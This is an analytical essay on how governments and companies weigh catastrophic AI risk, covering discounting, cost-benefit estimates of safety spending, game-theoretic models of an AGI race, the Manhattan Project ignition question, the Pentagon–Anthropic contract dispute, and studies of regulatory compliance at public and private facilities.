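American agencies have used annual discount rates between 2% and 7%. A million deaths a century from now count as about 138,000 deaths today at 2%, about 52,000 at 3%, and about 1,150 at 7%. The choice of rate can affect an estimate more than the science does. Senator Whitehouse's office (2020) complained that the analysis for repealing an earlier limit on power plants had cut the social cost of carbon from $45 a ton to as little as $1 by using a higher rate and counting only domestic damage.

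Discounting future losses makes sense for many purposes, because money invested today grows, so a small sum now could pay for a larger loss later, and because people in the future will probably be richer. But no investment can compensate people after humanity has died out. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) also points out that the usual discount rates are far higher than the yearly probability of such a catastrophe, so they reduce the weight of future people's losses much more than the chance that those people will never exist could justify. Its main calculation uses a discount rate of zero and values all generations equally.

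Companies do no better than states, since investors commonly discount future profits at 8% or more. Discounting matters less for AI risk than for climate change if the danger is close. At a 7% discount rate, a disaster ten years away still counts for about half as much as one today, and most of its victims are already alive. People disagree more about those who would never be born if humanity went extinct. Some philosophers consider this an enormous loss, while many other people don't think it is a loss to anyone.

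Some countries have appointed officials to speak for future generations, without much success. In 2001 Israel's parliament appointed a commissioner who could ask for time to study bills, but it let the post lapse after one term. Hungary created an independent ombudsman in 2008 and demoted the job to a deputy's post four years later. Since 2016 Wales has had a commissioner who can criticize public bodies but not overrule them. In 2019 the Welsh government dropped plans for a motorway that the commissioner had opposed, though it cited the cost and the damage to wildlife.

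Courts have more power. In 2021 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that the country's climate law left too much of the work of cutting emissions until after 2030, which would restrict the freedom of younger people. Parliament tightened the targets within months. But the court was protecting young people who were already alive and could bring a case, so the ruling does little for anyone born in 2100.

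### What the safety of living citizens would justify

Even if a government is entitled to ignore foreigners and people who don't yet exist, it might still spend far more on preventing catastrophes than governments do now. Shulman and Thornley give the fullest version of this argument in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, which defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people.

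They start with estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord for the next 100 years: a 10% risk of an existential catastrophe from AI, a 3% risk of one from engineered pandemics, and a 5% risk of a full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance that at least one of the three happens is

*1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17%*.

If the risk is the same in every decade, the risk per decade is the *x* for which

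*1 − (1 − x)¹⁰ = 17%*,

or about 1.85%. The world will have fewer than nine billion people over the next decade, so a catastrophe that killed five billion would kill at least five in nine. An American's risk of dying in one during the decade is therefore at least 5/9 × 1.85%, or 1.03%. About 6% of Americans will die of something else first, which brings the figure down to roughly 1%. Shulman and Thornley note that this is about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

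They then consider a set of precautions that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, including better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, a system that looks for new pathogens in wastewater, and research on AI safety. They assume that together these would reduce the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Each American's risk of death would fall by about 0.055 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years reduces that to $646 billion, which is still well above the cost. Americans alive today would receive about $517 billion of the benefit.

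These are cautious assumptions. The benefits are more than 20 times the cost with the department's main figure of $11.8 million a life, a 3% discount rate and a 0.5-point reduction in risk, which Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic.

Several of the inputs are open to question. More than half of the 17% comes from AI, and that share rests on one philosopher's judgment about a technology that did not yet exist when he made it. Scientists dispute how much smoke burning cities would send into the atmosphere, so the estimate that a nuclear war would kill five billion people is uncertain. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that the danger may also be lower in this decade than in later ones.

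The total risk matters less than it seems to, though, because the value of the precautions depends on how much they reduce it. They would pay for themselves if they reduced it by about 0.06 percentage points. That is about one thirtieth of the risk if the risk for the decade is 1.85%, but almost a third if it is really 0.2%, which is a lot to expect of an untried program. Shulman and Thornley estimate a reduction of 0.1 points, but they do not derive this figure. They ask readers to imagine 1,000 worlds like this one and to agree that the precautions would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them.

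The AI part of the spending is easier to defend than the whole. Most of the $400 billion would go toward preventing pandemics, and COVID-19 alone can justify that. If a pandemic that costs the country $16 trillion comes about once a century, reducing its yearly probability from 1% to 0.8% is worth $32 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley allow at most $10 billion over the decade for AI safety and governance. By their method, this would be worth the money to Americans if it had a one in 65,000 chance of preventing a global catastrophe. Someone who thought Ord's estimate for AI was a hundred times too high could still support the spending.

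They also argue that voters would accept a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis, and that it would reduce the risk of extinction by almost as much as one that gave enormous weight to future generations. If they are right, neglect of future people is not the main reason governments do so little about catastrophes. Whether a government counts foreigners' losses matters more to the result. A measure that cost $1 trillion and reduced the risk by 0.1 points would be too expensive for the United States alone, but worth the money for a group of countries that shared the bill.

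### A larger estimate, for AI alone

The economist Charles Jones reaches much bigger numbers. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, begins with COVID-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output in response to a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than a year's output per person. His model weighs what people consume today against the chance of living to enjoy the future. If *s* is the share of output that a country spends on reducing the risk, the best choice satisfies

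*s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life*.

Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones's cautious first guess is 0.01. He multiplies this by a risk of 1% and by a value of life equal to 180 years of average consumption, which gives 1.8%.

In Jones's full model, each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before. He assumes a 1% chance of extinction after ten years. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's output would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade. If people also care about one future generation as large as the present one, the figure rises to 29.5%.

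Nobody knows the right inputs, so Jones ran the model ten million times with values drawn from wide ranges. The optimal spending averaged 8.1% of output, with no weight on future generations. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs, but zero in 33% of them, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. With his main assumptions, the first dollar spent buys about three dollars' worth of safety. If the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, that dollar buys only about 30 cents' worth, so a government would do better not to spend it.

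The weakest part of the model is the link between money and safety. At 8.1% of output, the United States would spend about $2.5 trillion a year, far more than the few thousand people who work on AI safety could use. Shulman and Thornley's $1 billion a year is closer to the amount of safety work that money could buy now. The model also takes AI development as given, so it doesn't show whether slowing down would be a cheaper way to reduce the risk.

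Self-interest could also make living citizens less cautious. In an earlier paper, Jones found that fairly large existential risks from AI could be worth taking if AI also reduced deaths from other causes. A 70-year-old with heart disease might accept a small chance of extinction for a good chance of a cure. Future generations, whom governments leave out, have the most to gain from waiting because they could get the same cure from a slower and safer program.

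### The gap

Public spending on AI safety is tiny beside any of these figures. Congress has allowed about $10 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government's main body for testing frontier models. Britain's AI Security Institute, the largest of its kind, had about £66 million ($88 million) for the 2025–26 financial year. Canada promised its own institute C$50 million over five years. Science and defense agencies pay for related research under other headings, so the full total is hard to know. Even if the American total were 50 times the center's budget, it would be $500 million a year, half of what Shulman and Thornley suggest and about one six-hundredth of the 1% of national output that most of Jones's runs support.

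A government's spending is an incomplete measure of its caution, because it can make companies pay for safety at little cost to itself. But it needs experts to write safety rules and check that companies obey them, and $10 million does not pay for many experts.

Indifference is one explanation for the gap. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* suggests instead that people may not understand what is at stake because nobody has put it in the monetary terms they use for other decisions. This seems less convincing for the American government, whose agencies routinely put a dollar value on lives. A third possibility is that officials know the argument but don't believe the risk estimates. In Jones's model, an official who cared about every citizen but put the chance of extinction at 0.1% might rightly spend nothing on reducing it.

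However, officials who are unsure how large the risk is should want to find out. If a risk of 0.1% justifies spending nothing and a risk of 1% justifies spending trillions, it is worth paying a great deal to learn which figure is closer. Testing frontier models is one of the few ways to do that. Disbelief in the risk could explain why the United States does not spend 8% of its output on AI safety, but it can't easily explain a testing budget of $10 million, unless officials are so sure the risk is low that no test could change their minds.

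Congress left most of the White House's pandemic plan unfunded, although it would have cost at most $9.3 billion a year, well below the $32 billion that a modest reduction in pandemic risk would be worth. It is more likely that legislators expected little reward for preventing a pandemic than that they were unaware of the risk or disbelieved it, since no official could doubt after 2020 that pandemics happen or that they are expensive. Legislators would have the same reason to neglect AI risk even if they accepted every number in Shulman and Thornley's paper.

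Britain's larger budget is harder to explain by whose losses a government counts. Britain has less than 1% of the world's people, and an American has as much to lose from a global catastrophe as a Briton does. If each government counted only its own citizens, the United States should spend more because it has more people. Britain may spend more because it expects a smaller share of the profits from frontier AI, so its officials have less to lose by looking for problems.

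## What changes when a government sees AI as a race against a rival state?

Many American officials, unlike most people in the British government, expect their country to build the most powerful AI first, and they think China will do it if the United States doesn't. The goal is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task at least as well as people, or superintelligence, which would do it far better. In February 2025 Vice President Vance told a conference in Paris that the future of AI was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". That July, President Trump called "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative, according to TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and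 Dung, 2026) quotes Trump from September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

Seeing AI as a race against a rival state is a form of national-security framing, which treats a technology chiefly as a way to defeat a rival or stay ahead of it. A government that thinks this way might account for all the harm an AI disaster would cause and still take the risk, because it also counts the harm of losing the race.

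### Whose survival is at stake

In their 1998 book *Security*, the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde explained how an issue comes to be treated this way, a process they called securitization. A leader says that something threatens the survival of the nation or of something else people value. If the audience agrees, the leader can take emergency measures ordinary politics would not allow, such as secret budgets or conscription. The danger may be real or imaginary. Buzan and his co-authors generally thought it better to return issues to ordinary politics, where people can argue about them.

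A leader could securitize AI, meaning present it as a threat that justifies emergency powers. If the threat is that humanity will lose control of AI, the leader would use those powers to inspect or stop projects, but if the threat is Chinese AI, the leader would use them to build American AI faster.

The political scientist Nathan Sears found it puzzling that states do so little about threats to humankind, since no nation would survive human extinction. Katzke and Futerman (2024) reply in *The Manhattan Trap* that a state may believe that removing a threat to humanity would expose the state itself to a more likely threat.

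In one example, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control of it. If the country holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction. It therefore goes ahead. But if a Chinese project would also carry a 10% chance of losing control, holding back would leave only a 2% chance of that disaster. Going ahead makes the danger to humanity five times as large, even though the United States considers nothing worse than extinction.

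Rendall and colleagues quote a similar warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials who find it unacceptable to lag behind a rival might tolerate a greater than one-in-ten chance of losing control of AI. The three compare this reasoning to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

### If the rival would do it anyway

In the running example, a state that counts all the harm refuses, because the expected harm of $500 billion exceeds the expected gain of $95 billion by $405 billion.

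Now suppose that if this state refuses, a rival will run the same project with probability *q*. Suppose too that whoever goes first ends the race, so the disaster can happen only once. Holding back then has an expected cost of *q* × $500 billion, and the state goes ahead if

*q* × $500 billion > $405 billion,

which means a probability above 81%. The state isn't ignoring anyone's losses. It thinks they will probably happen whatever it does, and it would rather have the gain.

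The state must also value a $95 billion gain for itself more than the same gain for its rival, or it would never do better by going first. If the rival would run its project anyway, and each project carries a 5% chance of disaster, going ahead raises the chance of at least one disaster from 5% to 9.75%. That adds $475 billion of expected harm for a gain of at most $95 billion. The argument for racing therefore works only if winning stops the rival from running its own project.

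The calculation so far assumes that a state that loses the race misses out only on the prize. If the state sees AI as a matter of national security, it may also count the rival's success as a loss, *R*. Holding back then costs *q* × ($500 billion + 0.95*R*), so the state goes ahead at a much lower *q*.

| Harm the state expects if the rival succeeds | Goes ahead if the rival is at least this likely to |
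|---|---|
| None | 81% |
| $100 billion | 68% |
| $1 trillion | 28% |
| $10 trillion | 4% |

A state that thinks losing the race would be as bad as the disaster will run the project if there is a 5% chance that its rival would. Political bias also makes a state willing to go ahead at a lower chance. A leader who counts the whole gain but only 40% of the harm would run the project at a 53% chance that the rival would, even if losing the race had no downside.

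*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains conflicting views on how bad losing would be. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AGI would let a country destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons in a first strike or build a perfect defense against them. A country with AGI might become far richer and stronger than its rival but still be unable to invade it safely. If he is right, coming second would be damaging but not fatal, and the bottom row of the table is a mistake. But Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe AGI can do, so a mistaken fear of being disarmed could start a race or even a war.

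### Who estimates the threat

Much of the evidence about a rival's plans is secret, and the people who hold it often benefit when the threat looks large. In the late 1950s the United States was ahead of the Soviet Union in missiles, but many American politicians believed in a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor. The Air Force, which wanted money for its own missiles, gave higher estimates of the Soviet force than the Army and Navy did. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed the launch sites, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had between 10 and 25 launchers for intercontinental missiles.

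AI companies, like government agencies, gain from the perceived threat of a foreign rival. In March 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model, OpenAI's chief lobbyist told the White House that the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing". TIME reports that he wanted fewer regulations. Rendall and colleagues compare such lobbying to past cases in which groups exaggerated foreign dangers when they had privileged information and something to gain.

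They also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, at least in public, but the evidence is mixed. In 2025 Alibaba's chief executive announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. The American government, however, has allowed Nvidia to sell some advanced chips to China, which is hard to reconcile with a race for survival.

If a state thinks its rival is 90% likely to go ahead when the true figure is 50%, it will run the project at a net cost of $405 billion, when holding back would have cost $250 billion. The mistake may be hard to discover afterward, because the rival may have sped up in response.

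Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to correct such estimates and hides the dangers of a country's own project. Katzke and Futerman expect a race to produce superintelligence quickly, in secret and without public input. Starting in 2022, the Biden administration planned for AGI in the White House Situation Room, and the details remain classified.

### The atmosphere in 1942

The Manhattan Project is the best-known case of a government facing a possible risk of human extinction during a race. In July 1942, at a meeting of physicists in Berkeley, Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might get hot enough to set off a nuclear reaction in the air's nitrogen, which could spread around the world. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the meeting, traveled to Michigan to tell his superior, Arthur Compton.

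Compton was horrified. Katzke and Futerman quote him as saying it was "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. He took the opposite of a national-security view, even though he had good reason to fear a German bomb.

Another physicist, Hans Bethe, soon found that Teller had overlooked effects that made the danger much smaller. Teller and two colleagues then calculated that burning air would lose energy faster than it produced it, so the fire would go out. The project continued, and the first test, in July 1945, did not ignite the atmosphere.

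In a 1959 interview with the novelist Pearl Buck, Compton seemed to say that he would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster had been above about three in a million. Bethe denied that there had ever been such a probability. Still, the limit would have been strict. With about 2.3 billion people alive, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone means an expected toll of roughly 7,000 deaths, about as many as the Second World War caused in six hours. A 5% chance of disaster is more than 15,000 times that limit.

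The scientists behaved well, but hardly anyone could have stopped them if they hadn't. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, whose committee investigated waste in military spending, asked about a huge and mysterious plant in Washington State. The secretary of war asked him to stop, and he did. Truman learned what the plant was for only after he became president in April 1945. The fullest report on the danger to the atmosphere appeared in 1946, a year after the bombs fell on Japan. It was secret, and it recommended further work because the argument was complicated and lacked good experimental support.

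Outside scrutiny might have mattered if the physicists had been wrong that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. In 1954, scientists from the same laboratory expected a hydrogen bomb test in the Marshall Islands to release energy equal to about six million tons of TNT. It released 15 million because they had misjudged how one form of lithium would behave. The philosopher Toby Ord has compared this serious error with the correct calculation about the atmosphere, which also came from a competent and worried group.

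The rival became less important to the Manhattan Project over time. Fear of a German bomb had been the main reason for the project, but by the end of 1944 Allied intelligence had found that Germany was far from building one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project when he heard. Almost everyone else stayed, and they tested the first bomb ten weeks after Germany surrendered.

The case is a weak precedent for AI in one important way. The physicists could calculate how fast hot nitrogen loses energy, but no AI developer has an equation that shows whether a system much more intelligent than people would obey them.

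### When shared ruin makes no difference

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that a race for AI would not slow down however large the danger became, contrary to what many people hope.

In his model, two countries are close to deploying AGI. The one that goes first pays a cost *I*. With probability *π* the AGI is safe and worth *V*, and the country that came second gets a share *S* of that value. If the AGI isn't safe, each country loses *D*. The expected results are

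first: *(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I*

second: *SπV − (1 − π)D*.

The expected loss from a disaster, *(1 − π)D*, is the same in both lines. It therefore cancels out when a country compares them, and going first is better whenever

*V > I ÷ [(1 − 2S)π]*.

The size of the disaster does not affect this condition at all.

Suppose the AGI is 95% likely to be safe, the second country gets nothing, going first costs $20 billion, and a disaster would cost each country $10 trillion. Going first is better than going second once the prize is worth more than $21 billion. A country with no rival would wait until the prize was worth $547 billion, because the prize would also have to cover its own expected harm. Someone who counted both countries' losses would wait until it was worth $1,074 billion.

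Tan calls the range between the first two figures the "suicide region", where countries deploy AGI even though they expect to lose from doing so. With a prize of $100 billion, a country expects to lose $425 billion if it goes first and $500 billion if it goes second. If the disaster were twice as bad, the country would still prefer to go first, and the top of the suicide region would rise from $547 billion to $1,074 billion.

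A government has even more reason to race if it trusts its own engineers more than its rival's. If American officials think their AGI has a 5% chance of causing a disaster and China's has a 6% chance, going first seems to save the country an extra $100 billion in expected losses, as much as the prize itself. This incentive grows with the size of the disaster they fear. Tan therefore predicts that a serious accident would not by itself slow the race and might speed it up.

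Tan proposes two remedies. One would make only the country that goes first pay extra for a disaster. That country would deposit money in advance and lose it if it deployed AGI without an independent safety certificate. The ideal deposit is 2*D*, or $20 trillion in the example, which he admits nobody could pay. But in his equations, where the country loses the deposit only if the AGI proves unsafe, a deposit above $1.5 trillion would remove the reason to go first for a $100 billion prize.

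Nobody has the authority to demand a deposit from the United States or China, as a government can from a company. The two countries would have to agree to provide deposits, and the race makes such an agreement difficult.

Tan's other remedy is to share the prize, since a country that will benefit even if it loses has less reason to hurry. The loser would have to receive 49% of the prize for both countries to wait until the prize justified the danger to both of them. A government that had promised voters dominance would struggle to persuade them to accept that.

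### Might the rival wait?

Tan's model has a country choose between going first and going second, but both countries could also wait, and then neither would lose anything. In the example, a country that expected its rival to wait would lose $425 billion by going ahead. It should go first only if it is nearly certain that the rival will not wait. Tan acknowledges that he starts with the race already under way and takes the rival's acceleration for granted.

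Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, start earlier, when each country is still choosing between careful and accelerated development. If either accelerates, both pay a shared cost *c*. Let *A* be the value of coming first, *B* the value of coming second, and *x* the chance that a careful country beats one that accelerates. A country facing a careful rival gains by accelerating only if

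*(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c*.

When the harm that two rival countries would share from an AI race is relatively small, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. When the shared harm is larger, they are in a coordination game, in which each still does best to race if the other races, but does best to hold back if the other holds back.

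If the expected cost of a disaster is $500 billion and a careful country would still have a 20% chance of winning against a rival that races, a country gains from breaking mutual restraint only if coming first is worth at least $1.67 trillion more than coming second. The size of the disaster affects the choice in this model because a country can avoid it if its rival is also careful.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that lasts many rounds. Countries can then stay restrained even when the final prize is tempting, if careful development brings greater benefits in the meantime and AGI is probably still far off. The second condition seems less likely to hold now than when they wrote. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, similarly suggests that accumulating risks could create conditions for cooperation.

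*The Manhattan Trap* is more hopeful still. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who thinks superintelligence would win a war should also expect the race to build it to be extremely dangerous. A rival might attack before it was finished, it might be impossible to control, and whoever did control it could dominate their own country as well as others. So each state should prefer that nobody builds it.

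Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with a game in which each country scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that races alone scores 2 and leaves the other with 0. With these scores, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above about 11%. In the running example, that threshold is 19% when losing does no extra harm, and 96% for a state that counts losing as a $10 trillion harm. Katzke and Futerman think states could be confident enough that a rival will hold back, because a project of this kind would need enormous data centers, which are hard to hide.

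Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, go furthest. They find that a country might have a selfish reason to join a moratorium on superintelligence, and sometimes to pause even while its rival races. They assume a 15% chance of catastrophe if the winner has raced and none if it has paused. Their equations give these results for two evenly matched countries in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible:

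| How bad a catastrophe is, compared with the value of a safe win | What the countries do |
|---|---|
| Less than 1.6 times | Both race |
| Between 1.6 and 8.9 times | Both race or both pause, depending on trust |
| More than 8.9 times | Both pause, even without trust |

If the loser gets 30% of the prize, the two limits fall to about 0.8 and 5.9, which supports Tan's idea of sharing the prize. In the running example, the disaster is 100 times as large as the gain, so both countries would pause.

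The apparent contradiction with Tan comes from one assumption. In the moratorium model, a country that pauses while its rival races still has an 18% chance of reaching superintelligence first and doing so safely, so pausing prevents some catastrophes. If a pause meant stopping work, that chance would be zero. Racing would then always be the better response to a racing rival, and the size of the catastrophe would cancel out, as it does for Tan.

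So the dispute is mostly about what happens to a country that waits. Waiting is pointless if the rival will certainly take the same risk, but worthwhile if the rival might wait too or if a careful country might still win. None of these models can show which is true of the United States and China, though they do show why it would be valuable to find out.

The models also leave out the interests of individual officials. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that they treat each country as a single rational actor, although a president also has to think about winning elections. And all the models that favor restraint do so only if leaders believe in the danger. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the White House until August 2025, told TIME that most people in the administration thought the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, was "overblown and unlikely to happen".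 Officials who hold that view might approve a dangerous project even without competition from China.

### Companies in the same trap

Companies can reason this way too. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. More companies in the race shift resources toward speed and make a catastrophe more likely. Once the market is large enough, companies keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good.

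The reason is much the same as in Tan's model. Wioletta Dziuda told her university's public policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), that a catastrophe would affect a company whether or not it was in the market, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win. This could explain why some executives raise billions of dollars to build AI while warning that it might kill everyone. They may also sincerely want regulation, because a rule that binds every company removes the pressure to keep up.

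In this model, governments can improve matters by limiting the number of competitors or by giving a few companies enough resources to pursue both speed and safety. They can also enter the race themselves with a public project designed to put safety before speed, which would make private companies more cautious in some circumstances.

But this assumes that the government's project would be careful. A government that joined the race to beat China could behave like another hurried competitor, with more money than the others. UChicago Harris mentions that Switzerland is pursuing a similar kind of public AI. Switzerland may find it easier to be patient, since nobody expects it to become the dominant world power.

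### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026 the US Defense Department and Anthropic argued publicly over which of them should set limits on AI. The department had given Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Anthropic's terms barred the department from using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. In a strategy issued in January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called for AI contracts to allow any lawful use. He also told the department to accept that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that doesn't reliably do what people intend.

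Anthropic refused to drop its two limits. It argued that current models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that the law did not yet account for what AI could do for surveillance. On February 27, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label usually meant for suppliers with links to foreign enemies. OpenAI announced an agreement with the department the same day. It accepted lawful use but said the contract reflected similar limits.

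Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the president's order and the designation, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case.

The department said that it had no plans for mass surveillance, and it reasonably argued that elected officials and the law, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces use their equipment. People who want states to control AI because states answer to the public ought to take this argument seriously. The dispute was also more about particular military uses than about the risk of a global catastrophe.

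Even so, the case goes against the idea that states are naturally more cautious than companies. The company wanted the stricter limits, and the government used its power as a customer to try to remove them. OpenAI's quick agreement also shows how little one company can achieve by refusing when a competitor will take the contract.

### Security officials who worry about control

National-security agencies have their own reasons to fear losing control of AI. Armies need weapons they can control, and people who plan for nuclear war are used to thinking about unlikely disasters. President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told TIME that "we have to take the possibility of dramatic misalignment extremely seriously". He saw no contradiction between safety and trying to win, because the goal of winning was AI that works for people. Even the Trump administration's 2025 plan described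 frontier systems as poorly understood and asked agencies to support research on controlling them, though it did not mention losing control of superhuman AI.

Not all security experts outside government favor racing either. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should focus on avoiding a strategic disaster on the way to AGI rather than on winning the race. In the 2025 collection, Miles Brundage warns that rivalry already leads companies to cut corners on safety. Sarah Kreps argues for speed because she thinks a long period of uncertainty about what each side can do would be more dangerous than AGI itself.

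So national-security framing doesn't always make officials ignore the danger. Sullivan's approach could produce a careful project, especially if the country had a comfortable lead and could give up some of it for safety. That care would be harder to maintain in a close race, when a month of testing might let the rival take the lead. Officials would also be under the most pressure then to keep bad results secret.

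The best evidence that rivals can recognize a shared danger is their diplomacy. In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. After a summit in September 2026, the American government announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Axios (*U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*).

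Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said AI should always remain under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that this agreement did not appear in any written statement from the talks.

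These talks fit the coordination game better than they fit Tan's model, since countries certain that their rival would never wait would have little to discuss. But neither government has promised to slow down or agreed to let the other inspect its data centers. A friendly meeting might persuade American officials that China has a 19% chance of holding back, but it could not give them the 96% confidence they would need if they thought losing the race was as bad as a $10 trillion disaster.

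## Who has been more careful when states and companies ran the same hazardous activity?

Governments and companies have both run power plants, hospitals, waterworks and nuclear sites for decades, sometimes under the same rules, so we can check the earlier arguments about their incentives against what they have done. The record doesn't favor states. Public agencies have broken pollution rules slightly more often than companies, and secret government programs did some of the worst damage. But companies have also caused terrible disasters, and how much they paid depended heavily on which government pursued them.

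### Pollution rules at public and private plants

Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, compared how well American public agencies and private firms obeyed the Clean Air Act and the Safe Drinking Water Act. They used records on 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals for the first law, and 4,277 water utilities for the second. Governments owned 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the water utilities. Public and private hospitals do much the same work, so differences in their behavior probably have something to do with ownership. The comparison also controlled for each facility's size or type, its past violations, local incomes, and differences between states and years.

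| Kind of violation | Extra violations at public facilities | Size of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Any breach of the Clean Air Act | 9% | About 1 percentage point, where the average is 11% |
| Serious breaches of the Clean Air Act | 20% | About 1 percentage point, where the average is 5% |
| Unsafe or improperly treated water | 14% | 0.02 more a year per utility |
| Failure to test water or report the results | 29% | 0.18 more a year per utility |

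The percentages reflect small absolute differences. A public water utility would commit one more health violation than a private one about every 50 years, and one more testing or reporting violation every five or six. When Konisky and Teodoro widened the air pollution comparison to every kind of large facility, the gap was small enough to be due to chance. An earlier study of water utilities by Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec concluded that ownership made little difference, although Konisky and Teodoro think its results broadly agree with theirs after allowing for the different methods.

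Regulators were also about 20% less likely to fine public power plants and hospitals that broke the Clean Air Act than private ones that did. Other differences in punishment were small and could easily be due to chance.

### Why a public agency might break more rules

Konisky and Teodoro assume that managers obey a rule if obeying costs them less than they expect to lose by breaking it. Suppose a filter costs $1 million, and going without it carries a 22% chance of a $5 million fine. A company would expect to lose $1.1 million in fines without the filter, so it buys one. If the regulator is a fifth less likely to fine a public utility, the utility would expect to lose only $880,000, so it doesn't buy the filter.

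The public manager may also find it harder to pay for the filter. A private utility can usually recover the money from its customers, but the head of a city waterworks may have to persuade elected officials to raise water bills, which could lose them votes. Levinson thought such political consequences mattered more to officials than money from the treasury.

A regulator has good reasons to be lenient with public operators. Fining a city takes money from the people the regulator is trying to protect, and the regulator can't close the only waterworks in town. A public operator can also ask friendly politicians for help. After the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a court case over a dam that threatened an endangered fish, Congress exempted the dam from the law.

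Konisky did not want people to read the study as a simple case for privatization. He said in Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* that selling public services could make them less accountable and lead to overspending on infrastructure. *Environmental Regulation* (Teodoro and Konisky, 2015) lists privatization among several remedies, along with subsidies to help agencies comply and better incentives for regulators.

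The study mostly concerns local governments, which own nearly all of the public water utilities, so it is weak evidence of how carefully a national government would run an AI project. But regulators could find it even harder to punish a national government. The Environmental Protection Agency could hardly shut down the Navy for polluting, and an AI regulator would have the same difficulty with a project that the president considered vital. Because government agencies are so hard to regulate, James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal concluded in 1977 that people who want more government regulation may have to leave the regulated activities in private hands.

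### Reactors under new owners

*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) studies what happened when American utilities sold about half the country's reactors to independent power companies, mostly around 2001. The utilities had charged prices set by regulators, while the new owners sold electricity in a competitive market. Some policymakers feared the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

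Hausman compared changes at the reactors that were sold with changes at those that were not. The sold reactors had fewer emergency shutdowns and fires, fewer serious enforcement actions by the safety regulator, and less radiation exposure among workers. They also produced more electricity.

Investors already owned most of the utilities that sold these reactors ("public utility" here means a business that serves the public), so the sales don't compare a state with a company. A utility with regulated prices could often pass the cost of a shutdown on to its customers, but an independent company that bought a reactor had to bear that cost itself. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells power at $60 a megawatt-hour brings in about $1.4 million a day, so a safety problem that closes it for a month costs the owner about $43 million in revenue.

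That is a strong incentive to prevent minor accidents, and Hausman claims no more than that. Nobody can measure the chance of a catastrophe directly, and limited liability still leaves owners with too little reason to prevent one. The incentive also depends on a regulator willing to close unsafe plants, and it might fail at a plant that is about to close anyway.

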